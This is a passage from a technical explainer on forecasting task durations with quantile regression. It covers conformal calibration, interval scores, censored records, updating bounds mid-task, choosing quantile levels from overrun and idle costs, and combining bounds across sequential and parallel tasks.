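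This line covers 95% of all tasks if sizes 1 to 10 are equally common. It covers 99.8% of tasks of sizes 5 and 6, but only 81% of those of sizes 1 and 10. More records would not help, since the line is already in its best position.

Angrist, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2004), in *Quantile Regression under Misspecification, with an Application to the U.S. Wage Structure*, worked out what the fitted line estimates when the true quantile curve isn't straight. The line minimises a weighted average of the squared gap between itself and the curve. The weights are roughly proportional to the density of outcomes near the true quantile. When the durations of large tasks vary more than those of small ones, that density is lower for large tasks, so they get less weight and the line may fit them worst.

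The approximation can still be good. Angrist and colleagues compared fitted lines with the actual quantiles of log earnings at each level of schooling, using 1980 US census data on men aged 40 to 49. The lines fit reasonably well at all five quantiles they plotted, from 0.10 to 0.90.

An analyst can look for a bend by plotting the share of held-out tasks that took longer than their bound against task size. In the example, adding x² as a predictor would remove the fault. However, each added term increases d/n, which lowers coverage on new tasks. This is one reason to adjust the bounds afterwards as well.

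### Conformal calibration

Conformalized quantile regression measures how far the fitted bounds miss on held-out tasks, then moves both bounds by the same amount. A planner with 399 past tasks could calibrate a 90% interval as follows.

1. Split the tasks at random into 300 for fitting and 99 for calibration.
2. Fit the bounds at τ = 0.05 and τ = 0.95 to the 300 tasks.
3. Give each of the 99 calibration tasks a score, which is the larger of (lower bound − actual duration) and (actual duration − upper bound).
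4. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest, Q.
5. For every new task, subtract Q from the lower bound and add Q to the upper bound.

The score is positive for a task outside its interval and negative for a task inside it. If the interval is 25 to 75 minutes, a task that took 90 minutes scores 15, one that took 20 minutes scores 5, and one that took 60 minutes scores −15. If Q is 6, calibration widens that interval to 19 to 81 minutes. If the original bounds were too wide, Q is negative and the interval shrinks.

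The 90th score gives 90% coverage if the new task is like the calibration tasks. The new task's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of ranking 90th or lower. The task's duration falls inside the calibrated interval in exactly those cases.

For n calibration tasks and a permitted miss rate α, the required rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A 90% interval needs at least 9 calibration tasks, and a 99% interval needs at least 99. With fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of scores, and only an infinitely wide interval would guarantee the promised coverage.

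A planner who cares mainly about overruns should calibrate the upper bound separately. The combined score controls only the total number of misses, so all of them could be overruns. For a separate upper bound at τ = 0.95, the score is the actual duration minus the bound. With 99 calibration tasks, the planner adds the 95th smallest score to the bound. Calibrating both ends separately made the intervals from neural networks about 13% longer in the tests that *Conformalized Quantile Regression* reports.

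Those tests used 20 random splits of each of the 11 data sets, with a target of 90%. The table gives some of the average results. Lengths are multiples of the average absolute outcome.

| Method | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression with conformal calibration | 90.0% | 3.06 |
| Neural network for the mean, with conformal calibration | 89.9% | 2.16 |
| Quantile neural network, uncalibrated | 88.5% | 1.49 |
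| Quantile neural network with conformal calibration | 90.1% | 1.40 |
| Quantile forest, uncalibrated | 92.6% | 2.23 |
| Quantile forest with conformal calibration | 90.3% | 1.41 |

Every calibrated method, including ridge regression, came close to 90% coverage, but the quantile methods did so with much shorter intervals. Calibrating the quantile forests also shortened their intervals considerably, partly because calibration made it possible to tune the quantile levels by cross-validation.

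Calibration can correct much larger errors. *Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction with Reliable Prediction Intervals* (Diao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a neural network to predict how long simulated jet engines would run before failing. In one test, the network's 80% intervals contained only 59% of the actual times before calibration and 80% after.

### What the guarantee leaves out

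The guarantee requires the calibration tasks and the new task to be exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to occur in any order. A new tool, a change of staff or a gradual slowdown would break this assumption. A poor quantile model makes the calibrated intervals wider but does not invalidate the guarantee.

*Modelling Territorial Dynamics through Statistical Mechanics* (2025) states the condition only for the calibration observations and new observations, once the model has been fitted. The planner can therefore fit the bounds to older tasks and calibrate them on the most recent ones, which are more likely to resemble the next task.

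If only the mix of tasks changes, weighting can restore average coverage. For example, if large tasks are now twice as common relative to small ones, each large calibration task should count twice as much when the planner ranks the scores. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) notes that this works when the change in the mix is known. Weighting doesn't help if tasks of the same size have started to take longer.

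The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration tasks, a particular planner's coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%. With 999 tasks, this falls to about 1 point.

Bounds that cover 90% of tasks overall can still cover some kinds of task more often than others. Suppose the fitted bounds in the running example were 6.5x and 13.5x minutes, which are too narrow and cover only 76% of tasks at every size. With many calibration tasks, Q would be about 6.7 minutes, and moving each bound outward by that amount would raise overall coverage to 90%. But coverage would be 99.9% at size 1 and only 84% at size 10, because 6.7 minutes is a much larger share of a 10-minute task than of a 100-minute one.

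Calibrating on the logarithm of duration would solve the problem here, because it multiplies or divides each bound by a fixed factor instead of shifting it by a fixed number of minutes. Another solution is to calibrate small and large tasks separately. The rank argument then applies within each group, but each group needs enough calibration tasks.

### Why coverage is not enough

An interval from minus infinity to infinity always contains the outcome, so Liu, de Paula and Tamer (2026), in *Prediction Sets and Conformal Inference with Interval Outcomes*, call the coverage requirement "vacuous" by itself. Even coverage of exactly 90% doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything about the tasks, because the forecaster could reach it by giving nine tasks in ten an infinite interval and the tenth an interval of zero width.

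A useful score must therefore penalise width as well as misses. For an interval from l to u with a permitted miss rate α, *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) gives the interval score, also called the Winkler score, as

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α = 0.1, so each minute outside the interval adds as much to the score as 20 minutes of width. An interval of 25 to 75 minutes scores 50 if the task takes 60 minutes, and 50 + 20 × 10 = 250 if it takes 85 minutes.

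The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses of the two bounds, multiplied by 2/α. It is a proper score, so a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the true quantiles. *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) points out that coverage is not a proper score.

The table applies these measures to the running example.

| 90% interval | Coverage | Average width (min) | Average interval score (min) |
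|---|---|---|---|
| True 5th to 95th percentile at each size | 90% | 54 | 68 |
| Standard OLS interval | 89.5% | 61 | 87 |
| 9.5 to 118 minutes for every task | 90% | 109 | 127 |
| 0 to 480 minutes for every task | Almost 100% | 480 | 480 |

The first three intervals have nearly the same coverage, but their scores differ widely. The last one, which predicts only that a task will fit into an eight-hour working day, has the highest coverage and by far the worst score.

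Average width alone can also mislead, since the narrowest interval with 90% coverage may miss more often on one side than the other. Luo and Zhou (2025), in *Conformal Thresholded Intervals for Efficient Regression*, seek such intervals for skewed outcomes. These intervals would do worse on the interval score, which favours leaving 5% of outcomes on each side. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) cites earlier work that considers intervals difficult, and perhaps impossible, to compare when their coverage is fixed but their quantile levels are not. Planners should therefore fix both quantile levels before comparing methods.

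In records that mix ten-minute tasks with week-long ones, the longest tasks dominate the average interval score. *QuantSightBench* (2026), which tests language models on forecasting quantities, computes the score on logarithms of the values. This measures errors as ratios, and the score remains proper.

### Testing on later tasks

A fair test fits the bounds to older tasks, calibrates them on more recent ones and measures how often they hold on the latest. A random split can hide a change in how long tasks take, because it mixes old and new tasks in every group. The groups are then exchangeable, so conformal calibration will appear to work even if it would fail on next month's tasks.

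Probabl's tutorial *Computing prediction intervals using quantile regression* tests day-ahead forecasts of electricity demand in time order. It trains boosted trees at τ = 0.05 and τ = 0.95 on up to two years of data, skips a week and tests them on the next 24 weeks, repeating this for five periods. The intervals contained only 77% of the outcomes instead of 90%. The tutorial doesn't separate the effect of changing demand from that of overfitting, but either would also affect a planner.

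The planner should also measure coverage separately for each end of the interval. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) recommends this because it shows which bound is at fault.

Checking coverage by group can reveal faults that don't show in the overall figure, as with the OLS intervals that were too narrow for large tasks. The groups should depend only on facts known before the task starts, such as its size or type. Probabl apparently groups its results by actual demand instead, and finds the worst coverage when demand is very low or very high. Even perfect bounds would show some of this pattern. In the running example, the highest correct upper bound is 149 minutes, so a group of tasks that took more than 150 minutes would have 0% coverage.

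Coverage measured on a small group of tasks is imprecise. If the true coverage is 90%, the measured coverage has a standard error of about 2 percentage points with 200 tasks and nearly 7 with 20. Measured coverage of 80% would therefore be strong evidence of a fault with 200 tasks, but only weak evidence with 20.

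## How should unfinished and interrupted tasks be handled?

Unfinished tasks should stay in the records, marked as unfinished. Their durations are censored: the planner knows only that they exceed the time spent so far. Leaving these tasks out, or treating the time so far as the full duration, makes upper bounds too low. Versions of quantile regression designed for censored data avoid this error, provided that the cut-off is unrelated to how much longer the task would have taken.

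### How censoring arises

Some tasks are unfinished when the analyst collects the data. A task that began on Monday and is still open on Friday has taken at least four days. Other tasks are stopped at a time limit. A supercomputer job stopped after two hours would have needed at least that long to finish. In *Improving Performance of HPC Systems Based on Robust Survival Machine Learning Methods*, Utkin, Konstantinov and colleagues treat jobs that miss their time window as censored, meaning that only a minimum duration is known. They predict durations with survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event. Much of the research on censoring comes from medicine, where many patients are still alive when a study ends.

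A task that someone pauses and later finishes isn't censored, as long as all records use the same measure, either working time or elapsed time. If someone stops a task and later restarts it from the beginning, the two attempts are separate records, and the first is censored.

The right method depends on whether the analyst knows the cut-off for tasks that did finish, meaning how long each could have run before its record was cut short. If the analyst exports the records on Friday, the cut-off for every task is the time from its start to Friday. But if staff sometimes cancel tasks, nobody knows when they would have cancelled a task that finished first. In *Censored Quantile Regression Redux*, Koenker calls the first case fixed censoring and the second random censoring.

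### What goes wrong in a small data set

Suppose ten similar tasks would take 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 15, 20 and 40 hours to finish. When the analyst collects the data, the two longest are still open, one after 11 hours and the other after 12. The table shows the true values alongside the results of three ways of handling the open tasks.

| Treatment of the two open tasks | Median (hours) | τ = 0.7 (hours) | τ = 0.8 (hours) | Mean (hours) |
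|---|---|---|---|---|
| True durations | 6 | 10 | 15 | 11.3 |
| Drop them | 5 | 8 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Record 11 and 12 hours as their durations | 6 | 10 | 11 | 7.6 |
| Treat them as censored | 6 | 10 | 15 | Not known |

Dropping the open tasks lowers every figure, because long tasks are the most likely to be open. Recording the cut-off time as their duration leaves the lower quantiles correct but lowers the upper bound from 15 hours to 11.

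The mean depends on exactly how long the open tasks will take, so it cannot be calculated from these records. But seven of the ten tasks finished within 10 hours and the other three took longer, so every quantile up to τ = 0.7 is known.

Estimating the quantile at τ = 0.8 requires an assumption about the open tasks, usually that they will behave like other tasks that lasted as long. Only one finished task lasted more than 12 hours, and it took 15, so 15 hours becomes the estimate for every level above 0.7. This happens to be right at τ = 0.8, but at τ = 0.9 the true value is 20 hours.

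If the 15-hour task had also still been open after, say, 13 hours, no recorded task would have finished after more than 10 hours. No method could then recover a quantile above 0.7 without assuming a shape for the tail, such as a lognormal. The same problem occurs when every task has the same time limit. If a quarter of tasks of some kind reach the limit, the records for that kind alone cannot give a 95% upper bound.

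### Powell's estimator for known limits

James Powell's method from the 1980s handles fixed censoring. It works for the same reason that quantiles survive taking logarithms, since replacing every duration above the limit with the limit never reverses the order of two durations. If the true τ-quantile for a task is b₀ + b₁x and its limit is C, the τ-quantile of its recorded duration is therefore the smaller of the two. Powell's estimator chooses the coefficients that minimise

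Σ pinball loss of [yᵢ − min(Cᵢ, b₀ + b₁xᵢ)]

Suppose a scheduler stops every task in the running example at 60 minutes. The true 95th percentile is about 14.9 minutes per unit of size, so it passes the limit just above size 4. At every larger size the recorded 95th percentile is 60 minutes, so an ordinary quantile line fitted to the records would be much too flat. Powell's line can keep rising above 60 because the formula compares the records with the limit, instead of the line, wherever the line is above the limit.

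However, the larger tasks then provide almost no information about the slope. *Censored Quantile Regression with Many Controls* (2023) describes a result showing that Powell's estimator is, in large samples, equivalent to ordinary quantile regression on the cases whose quantile lies below the limit. Here those are the tasks of sizes 1 to 4. The 149-minute bound for size 10 would be an extrapolation from much smaller tasks, and the records could not show whether the line bends between sizes 4 and 10.

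The calculation is also harder than in ordinary quantile regression because the total loss can have several local minima, and a search may stop at the wrong one. Even finding the global minimum does not always help. In Koenker's simulations, an exhaustive search occasionally chose coefficients very far from the true ones, and a simpler search that started from a plausible value often did better.

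### Portnoy's estimator for random censoring

Stephen Portnoy's method, published in 2003, requires cut-off times only for unfinished tasks. It splits each unfinished task into two weighted parts. One part stays at the cut-off, and the other moves to an extremely long duration. This works because a quantile depends only on how many tasks lie on each side of it, so the method does not have to estimate how long the task would have taken.

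Suppose the fitted quantile reaches a task's cut-off at level τᵢ, so that a share τᵢ of similar tasks would have finished by then. For any higher level τ, the part that stays at the cut-off has weight

w = (τ − τᵢ) / (1 − τᵢ)

This is the probability that a task lasting beyond the τᵢ-quantile still finishes below the τ-quantile. In the small data set, τᵢ is 0.7 for both open tasks. At τ = 0.8, each has a weight of 0.1/0.3 = 1/3 at its cut-off and the remaining 2/3 far to the right. A forecast of 12 hours then has 7 + 2/3 = 7.67 tasks at or below it, fewer than the required 8. A forecast of 15 hours has 8.67, so 15 hours is the bound.

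Without predictors, this gives the same quantiles as the Kaplan–Meier curve, the standard estimate of the share of patients who survive beyond each time. With predictors, Portnoy's method replaces the single forecast with a line and works upwards from the lowest quantile levels, setting each unfinished task's weight when the line reaches that task's cut-off. *Quantile calculus and censored regression* (2010) notes that this causes difficulties when fitted quantiles cross. A line that has passed an unfinished task's cut-off may fall below it again at a higher quantile level.

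Working upwards also means the formula must be right at all the lower levels. If it leaves out a bend in the median, the error can distort the 95% bound. *The comparison of censored quantile regression methods* lists the same requirement for a related method by Peng and Huang. It also describes a method by Wang and Wang that avoids this requirement by estimating the distribution separately around each set of predictor values.

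Portnoy's method also assumes that, among tasks with the same predictor values, the cut-off is independent of the duration. This is usually true when the cut-off is an export date, but it may not be for cancellations, since staff tend to cancel the tasks that are going worst. The remaining tasks are then quicker than the cancelled ones would have been, so the upper bound is too low. Powell's method has a similar problem if users request longer limits for jobs they expect to be slow. Adding predictors that explain the cancellations or the limits can help.

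When the analyst knows every cut-off, either Powell's or Portnoy's method can be used, and Portnoy's may be more precise even though it uses less information. Koenker simulated records with about 30% censoring, a constant cut-off and normal errors of constant spread. With 100 records, the typical error in the slope of the median line was 0.106 for Portnoy's method, 0.107 for Peng and Huang's and 0.125 for Powell's. Powell's criterion leaves out a task once the forecast exceeds its cut-off, even though the time recorded up to then is still informative. These simulations cover only the median, so the gap may differ for an upper bound.

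### Calibrated bounds for censored durations

Ordinary conformal calibration compares bounds with actual durations, which are unknown for unfinished tasks. A lower bound can still be calibrated by recording each unfinished task's time up to the cut-off as its duration. The true duration is at least as long, so a lower bound that holds for the recorded durations also holds for the true ones.

This bound may be far too low. In *Conformalized Survival Analysis*, Candès, Lei and Ren (2021) give an example in which durations and cut-offs are both exponentially distributed with a mean of 60 minutes. The correct 90% lower bound is 6.3 minutes, but the bound from recorded durations is only 3.2. They also prove that a method can guarantee coverage of the true durations for every possible distribution only if it also covers the recorded ones. A better bound therefore requires some knowledge of how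 the cut-offs arise.

Their method uses that knowledge as follows. It requires a known cut-off for every task.

1. Choose a threshold, say 60 minutes, and keep only the calibration tasks whose cut-off is at least that long.
2. Replace any duration above 60 minutes with 60. Every remaining task now has a known value, whether or not it finished.
3. Weight each task by 1 divided by the probability that a task with its predictor values has a cut-off of at least 60 minutes. This corrects for kinds of task that step 1 removed more often.
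4. Calibrate the lower bound on these weighted values, and never let it exceed 60 minutes.

A higher threshold allows higher bounds but leaves fewer tasks for calibration. In large samples, coverage is right if the analyst estimates either the cut-off probabilities or the duration quantiles well, even if the other estimate is poor.

Candès and colleagues tested the method in four simulated settings, two of them with 100 predictors. Almost exactly 90% of the true durations were above its 90% lower bounds. The methods of Powell, Portnoy, and Peng and Huang missed the 90% target in most cases, as did two standard survival models. The true quantiles were not linear in the predictors, so the test mainly shows what happens when the assumed formula is wrong.

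With real censored records, we can calculate only a range for the coverage of a lower bound, which is the share of tasks that last at least as long as their bound. Coverage is at least the share of tasks known to have lasted that long, and at most 1 minus the share known to have finished sooner. For 14,861 people with COVID-19, of whom 484 had died, both ends of the range were close to the 99% target.

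Later methods relax some of these restrictions. *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs* (Gui, Hore and colleagues, 2022) replaces the fixed threshold with adaptive ones to get less cautious bounds, and applies the method to the time users stay active on a mobile app. When the cut-offs of finished tasks are unknown, an analyst can draw plausible values from the estimated distribution of cut-offs, keeping each one longer than the task's duration. *A Multi-Cohort Validation of Censoring-Aware Conformal Lower Predictive Bounds* (2026) uses this approach for cancer patients.

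Planners usually need an upper bound more than a lower one, but methods for upper bounds are less developed. *Two-sided conformalized survival analysis* (Holmes and Marandon, 2024) gives both bounds only for cases similar enough to the uncensored ones, and a lower bound for the rest. Mao (2026), in *Conformal prediction for censored life history data*, notes that useful upper bounds require records that follow cases for long enough. His method predicts outcomes only up to a fixed horizon that the records support. It also makes use of unfinished cases, because an interval can sometimes be checked before the final duration is known. For example, if the interval is 25 to 75 minutes and a task is still open after 80, its duration is already known to fall outside the interval.

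### Updating a bound while a task runs

A task in progress is censored too, and the planner can use the time so far to update its bound. Suppose a share F of such tasks would have finished by now. Among the remaining share 1 − F, the proportion that finish before the original quantile at level u is (u − F)/(1 − F). This has the same form as Portnoy's weight. Setting it equal to τ gives the level of the new bound:

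u = F + τ(1 − F)

Wang, Crawford and colleagues (2023) use an equivalent formula in *reslife*, an R package for remaining lifetimes, but subtract the time already elapsed.

A task of size 5 in the running example starts with a 95% upper bound of about 75 minutes. By 65 minutes, 84% of such tasks would have finished. If this one is still running then, u = 0.841 + 0.95 × 0.159 = 0.992, and its new 95% upper bound is the original quantile at that level, 86 minutes.

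| Minutes elapsed | Share that would have finished | New level for the 95% bound | Median forecast (min) | 95% upper bound (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.950 | 50 | 75 |
| 40 | 25% | 0.963 | 55 | 77 |
| 50 | 50% | 0.975 | 60 | 79 |
| 65 | 84% | 0.992 | 71 | 86 |
| 75 | 95% | 0.998 | 80 | 92 |

To apply this with quantile regression, the planner needs forecasts at many quantile levels, not just 0.05 and 0.95. F is the level whose forecast equals the elapsed time.

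Cutting off the part of the original interval that has already passed doesn't work. At 65 minutes, this would leave an interval of 65 to 75 minutes, but 32% of the tasks still running will take longer than 75. If the original interval leaves out 5% of tasks on each side, its coverage after such a cut is above 90% before the median completion time and below 90% after it.

The updated bound depends heavily on the far tail. If the durations of size-5 tasks were lognormal, the initial upper bound would be only 3 minutes higher, but the updated bound at 65 minutes would be 98 minutes instead of 86. Quantiles that extreme are also hard to estimate from a few hundred records.

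Another approach is to fit quantile regression directly to the remaining time of past tasks that lasted at least as long as the current one has run so far. This can use information that arrives after a task starts, though it doesn't create more records of long tasks. *Smoothed quantile residual life regression analysis* (Kim, Choi and Kang, 2024) does this for HIV patients, using blood measurements from successive hospital visits and weights that correct for censoring.

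*History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Wang, Levis and colleagues, 2026) calibrates two-sided prediction intervals for cases still running at a chosen time. In simulations, coverage was close to the 90% target. Compared with intervals based only on initial information, the typical interval was 5% to 23% shorter at one decision time and 34% to 75% shorter at a later one. The intervals can cover too few cases if the model of when observation gets cut off is wrong.

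A task's progress can be more useful for predicting its remaining time than how long it has already run. In *Duration Prediction for Proactive Replanning*, Sellner and Simmons simulated robots that sometimes got stuck in sand while moving. Their predictor gave more weight to past observations from similar states, such as the same distance travelled, so it could forecast a delay before the robot overran. Planning software that received these updates earned 28.5% more reward than when it assumed every task would take its scheduled time. The software used only the mean of each predicted distribution, so the experiment shows that updating a forecast helps but does not test updated bounds.

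Hospitals can use similar updates to decide when to prepare the next patient. *‘It is Time to Prepare the Next patient’* describes a system that collects sensor data during gallbladder operations and alerts staff on a tablet when it is time to start, ideally 25 minutes before the last suture.

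## How should a planner choose and combine bounds?

A planner should choose the quantile level by comparing the cost of an overrun with the cost of idle time. If a minute of overrun costs four times as much as an idle minute, the best allowance is the 80th percentile. A bound for the whole plan needs its own calculation, which includes any causes of delay the tasks share, because adding up the bounds for separate tasks does not give one.

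### Choosing the level from costs

Suppose each minute that a task runs over its allowance costs 4, and each unused minute costs 1. Let a be the allowance and F(a) the share of tasks that finish within it. By the same reasoning as for the pinball loss, one more minute of allowance adds 1 × F(a) to the expected cost and saves 4 × (1 − F(a)). The best allowance is where the two are equal:

F(a) = overrun cost / (overrun cost + idle cost) = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

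For a task of size 5 in the running example, with a mean of 50 minutes and a standard deviation of 15, the 80th percentile is about 63 minutes.

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. *Bilevel Optimization for Feature Selection in the Data-Driven Newsvendor Problem* (2022) gives the same formula for the best order, based on the cost of each missed sale and each unsold item. *Variable Selection for Feature-Based Newsvendor* (2026) points out that the best order is a conditional quantile when demand depends on facts known beforehand. Quantile regression can therefore estimate it directly.

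The pinball loss is this cost on a different scale. At τ = 0.8, multiplying it by 5 gives the costs of 4 and 1, so a planner can convert a model's average pinball loss on held-out tasks into an average cost per task. But if some past durations are censored, minimising the pinball loss no longer gives the right allowance. *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (2026) proposes a different loss for records that always include the past order quantity, which corresponds to a task's time limit.

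Planners seldom know the two costs exactly, but moderate errors in estimating them raise the expected cost only slightly. The table shows the expected cost for a size-5 task when the true costs are 4 and 1 but the planner assumes a different ratio.

| Assumed overrun cost per idle cost | Quantile level | Allowance (min) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50 | 29.9 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 56 | 23.0 |
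| 4 (correct) | 0.80 | 63 | 21.0 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 68 | 22.3 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 75 | 26.2 |

Misestimating the ratio by a factor of two raises the expected cost by less than 10%. Defaulting to the median raises it by 42%, and defaulting to a 95% bound raises it by 25%.

A planner could also try to estimate the costs from past decisions. Olivares, Terwiesch and Cassorla (2008), in *Structural Estimation of the Newsvendor Model*, did this for 258 heart operations at one hospital. They distinguish the forecast time, which is purely statistical, from the reserved time, which also depends on costs. The hospital reserved time as if an idle minute cost about 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as a minute of overrun, and most operations overran. But Olivares and colleagues also suspected that overconfidence affected the forecasts and that some surgeons understated durations to fit their cases into the schedule.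 Costs inferred this way can therefore reflect poor forecasts instead of what the hospital wanted.

### When any overrun costs the same

The formula assumes that the penalty for a wrong estimate grows in proportion to the minutes of error. This is wrong for a computer job that loses all its work when it reaches its time limit, because needing one more minute is as bad as needing another hour.

Suppose any overrun costs 100, however short, and each idle minute still costs 1. An extra minute of allowance now saves 100 only if the task would have finished during that minute, which has a probability of about f(a), the density of durations at the allowance. The best allowance satisfies

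1 × F(a) = 100 × f(a)

This gives 72 minutes for a size-5 task, which is the 93rd percentile, and 129 minutes for a size-10 task, which is only the 83rd. Durations of large tasks are more spread out, so each extra minute prevents fewer overruns.

With a fixed penalty, no single quantile level is right for all tasks. The planner needs forecasts at many levels to calculate the expected cost of each possible allowance.

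### Upper bounds, lower bounds and widths

Upper bounds are suited to promised dates and reservations. Dexter, Traub and Lebowitz (2001), in *Scheduling a delay between different surgeons' cases in the same operating room*, used them where two surgeons share a room and must finish within regular hours. The second surgeon should start early enough to finish within those hours even if the cases take as long as the upper bound. Any time left between the two surgeons' cases then protects the second surgeon from delay if the first runs late.

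*Prediction Bounds for Case Scheduling* gives an example in which a manager wants to move a knee operation to another room at 2 p.m., but the anaesthesiologist must leave by 5 p.m. One surgeon's median time is 1.6 hours and another's is 2.3, so either surgeon would probably finish in time. The 90% upper bounds are 2.2 and 13.8 hours, so only the first surgeon's operation fits safely. The second bound is high because it accounts for the uncertainty of having only two past cases. An ordinary quantile regression bound would not account for that uncertainty.

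A lower bound helps when something must be ready by the time a task ends. Dexter and Traub (2000), in *Statistical method for predicting when patients should be ready*, proposed having each patient ready by the 5% lower bound for the end of the previous operation. The surgical team then has a 5% risk of waiting for the patient. They chose this level by comparing the value of a patient's time with that of a surgical team, using national salary data. If waiting costs are proportional to time, a 5% level means that a minute of the team's time is worth 19 minutes of the patient's. In simulations based on real case durations, the team waited in 5.0% to 5.3% of cases.

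The planner should update these bounds while the task runs, as *Automatic Updating of Times Remaining in Surgical Cases* (Dexter, Epstein and colleagues, 2009) does for operations in progress.

Lower bounds also show whether there will almost certainly be time to do something else while a task runs. A size-5 task has a lower bound of about 25 minutes, so a colleague could safely use its operator's desk for 20 minutes. If the colleague needed the desk for 40 minutes, the task would finish first a quarter of the time, even though its median duration is 50 minutes.

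The width of a task's interval shows where extra time reduces the risk of an overrun most. Sellner and Simmons point out that taking the same amount of time from two tasks can change their overrun risks by very different amounts. Suppose two tasks both average 50 minutes, with standard deviations of 5 and 15 minutes, and the planner has reserved the 95th percentile for each. Cutting five minutes from each reservation raises the overrun risk from 5% to 26% for the predictable task but only to 9% for the variable one. A planner who must shorten the schedule should therefore cut the variable task's reservation first.

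Width also matters when ordering tasks. If the variable task goes first and the second is due to start at minute 50, the second starts 6 minutes late on average. In the opposite order, the average delay is 2 minutes. Dexter's *Bayesian prediction bounds and comparisons of operating room times* likewise recommends considering both scheduled time and variability when deciding which of a surgeon's cases should go first.

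An unusually wide interval is also worth investigating, since the cause may be a missing predictor or a lack of similar past tasks.

Sometimes the planner can choose between several ways of doing a task. Dinda's *Online Prediction of the Running Time of Tasks* describes software that forecasts a program's running time on each available computer, so that users can pick the one most likely to meet a deadline, which may not be the fastest on average. If the deadline is 60 minutes, a computer with a median running time of 55 minutes and a 95% upper bound of 60 is a better choice than one with a median of 50, a 95% upper bound of 75 and a 25% chance of missing the deadline.

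### When the mean is the right forecast

The mean is the right forecast for total workload or expected cost. The expected total for any set of tasks is the sum of their means, even if their durations are skewed or they tend to run late together. Medians don't add up this way. Among the software tasks described earlier, those that developers had estimated at one hour took a median of one hour and a mean of 1.6. A hundred such tasks would take about 160 hours, though the sum of their medians is 100.

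OLS is therefore a good choice for forecasting how many staff hours a year's tasks will need, or what a batch of jobs will cost when the price is proportional to running time. When the records are strongly skewed, a few extreme tasks can make the estimated mean unstable, but using the median instead would make the total too low.

To decide how much capacity to reserve for that workload, a planner still needs a quantile, but it should be a quantile of the total. *The Timing of Staffing Decisions in Hospital Operating Rooms* applies the newsvendor rule to the total operating-room hours a medical specialty uses in a day, because overtime depends on the whole day's work.

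Suppose a team does ten independent size-5 tasks one after another, and overtime costs four times as much as idle time. The team should reserve the 80th percentile of the total, which is 540 minutes. Adding the 80th percentiles of the ten tasks would give 626 minutes, nearly an hour and a half too much.

### Tasks in sequence

Upper bounds don't add up because independent tasks seldom all run late together. The variances of independent durations do add up, so the standard deviation of a total grows only with the square root of the number of tasks. For ten size-5 tasks:

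sum of the 95% bounds: 10 × 74.7 = 747 minutes

95% bound on the total: 500 + 1.645 × 15 × √10 = 578 minutes

If the tasks are independent, the chance that they take more than 747 minutes in total is about one in ten million. The sum of the lower bounds is similarly too low, at 253 minutes instead of the correct 422.

Shared causes of delay narrow the gap between the two upper figures. If one slow tester checks all ten tasks, or they all depend on the same unreliable server, a delay to one makes delays to the others more likely. With a correlation of r between every pair of tasks, the variance of the total for n tasks is

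n × 15² × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The table gives the resulting 95% bounds, assuming the total is normally distributed. The buffer is the time reserved beyond the expected total, as a percentage of that total.

| Correlation | 95% bound, ten tasks (min) | Buffer, ten tasks | Buffer, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 578 | 16% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 631 | 26% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 683 | 37% | 35% |
| 1 | 747 | 49% | 49% |

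Even a modest correlation between tasks can greatly increase the buffer a large project needs. With 100 independent tasks, a buffer of 5% is enough, but a correlation of 0.2 raises it to 23%.

*PERT 21* (Trietsch and Baker, 2011) represents shared causes by multiplying every task duration in a project by the same random factor. As the number of tasks grows, the project's relative spread approaches that of the shared factor instead of falling to zero.

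They tested the independence assumption on five real projects. For each project, they calculated the probability that the total time would be no more than the actual total, assuming independent tasks and unbiased estimates. Three of the five probabilities were below 1% or above 99%, which should happen very rarely under those assumptions. The totals varied far more between projects than they would if the tasks were independent.

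Some of this dependence disappears if the model includes its causes. If one team is always slow, including team as a predictor raises the forecasts for all its tasks, and the remaining errors are less correlated. But if the fitted bounds are too low for a certain kind of task, the error affects every such task in the plan and does not average out.

The same issue can arise within a single task. Dinda predicts a program's running time from forecasts of the computer's load in each successive second. The errors in these load forecasts are correlated, so his formula for the variance of their sum includes the covariance of every pair.

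### Tasks in parallel

When a step needs the results of several tasks running at once, it can't start until the slowest one finishes. If five independent tasks each have a 90% upper bound, the chance that all five finish within their bounds is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

If the five tasks are independent, the planner needs a level of 0.9^(1/5) = 0.979 for each to be 90% sure that all five finish in time. For size-5 tasks, this raises the allowance from 69 minutes to about 81. If the planner does not know whether the tasks are independent, a level of 0.98 is enough, because the chance that at least one task overruns is then at most 5 × 2% = 10%.

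If shared causes of delay make the five tasks tend to run late together, the tasks also tend to finish on time together, so the chance that all five meet their 90% bounds is higher than 59% and could be as high as 90%. Shared causes of delay have the opposite effect on tasks in sequence.

The average finishing time also rises when several tasks run in parallel. Five size-5 tasks take 50 minutes each on average, but the last one finishes after 67 minutes on average. A plan that allows only the average duration for each task is therefore too short wherever several tasks must finish before the next can start, even if every forecast is unbiased.

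### Simulating a whole plan

Real plans mix sequential and parallel tasks, and simulation can handle both. Simulation needs fitted quantiles at many levels, such as every 0.01 from 0.01 to 0.99.

1. For each task, draw a random number between 0 and 1 and use it as a quantile level. The task's simulated duration is its forecast at that level.
2. Work through the plan, adding the durations of tasks in sequence and taking the latest finishing time wherever parallel tasks meet.
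3. Record when the plan finishes, and repeat the process, say, 10,000 times.
4. Take the 95th percentile of the recorded finishing times as the 95% upper bound.

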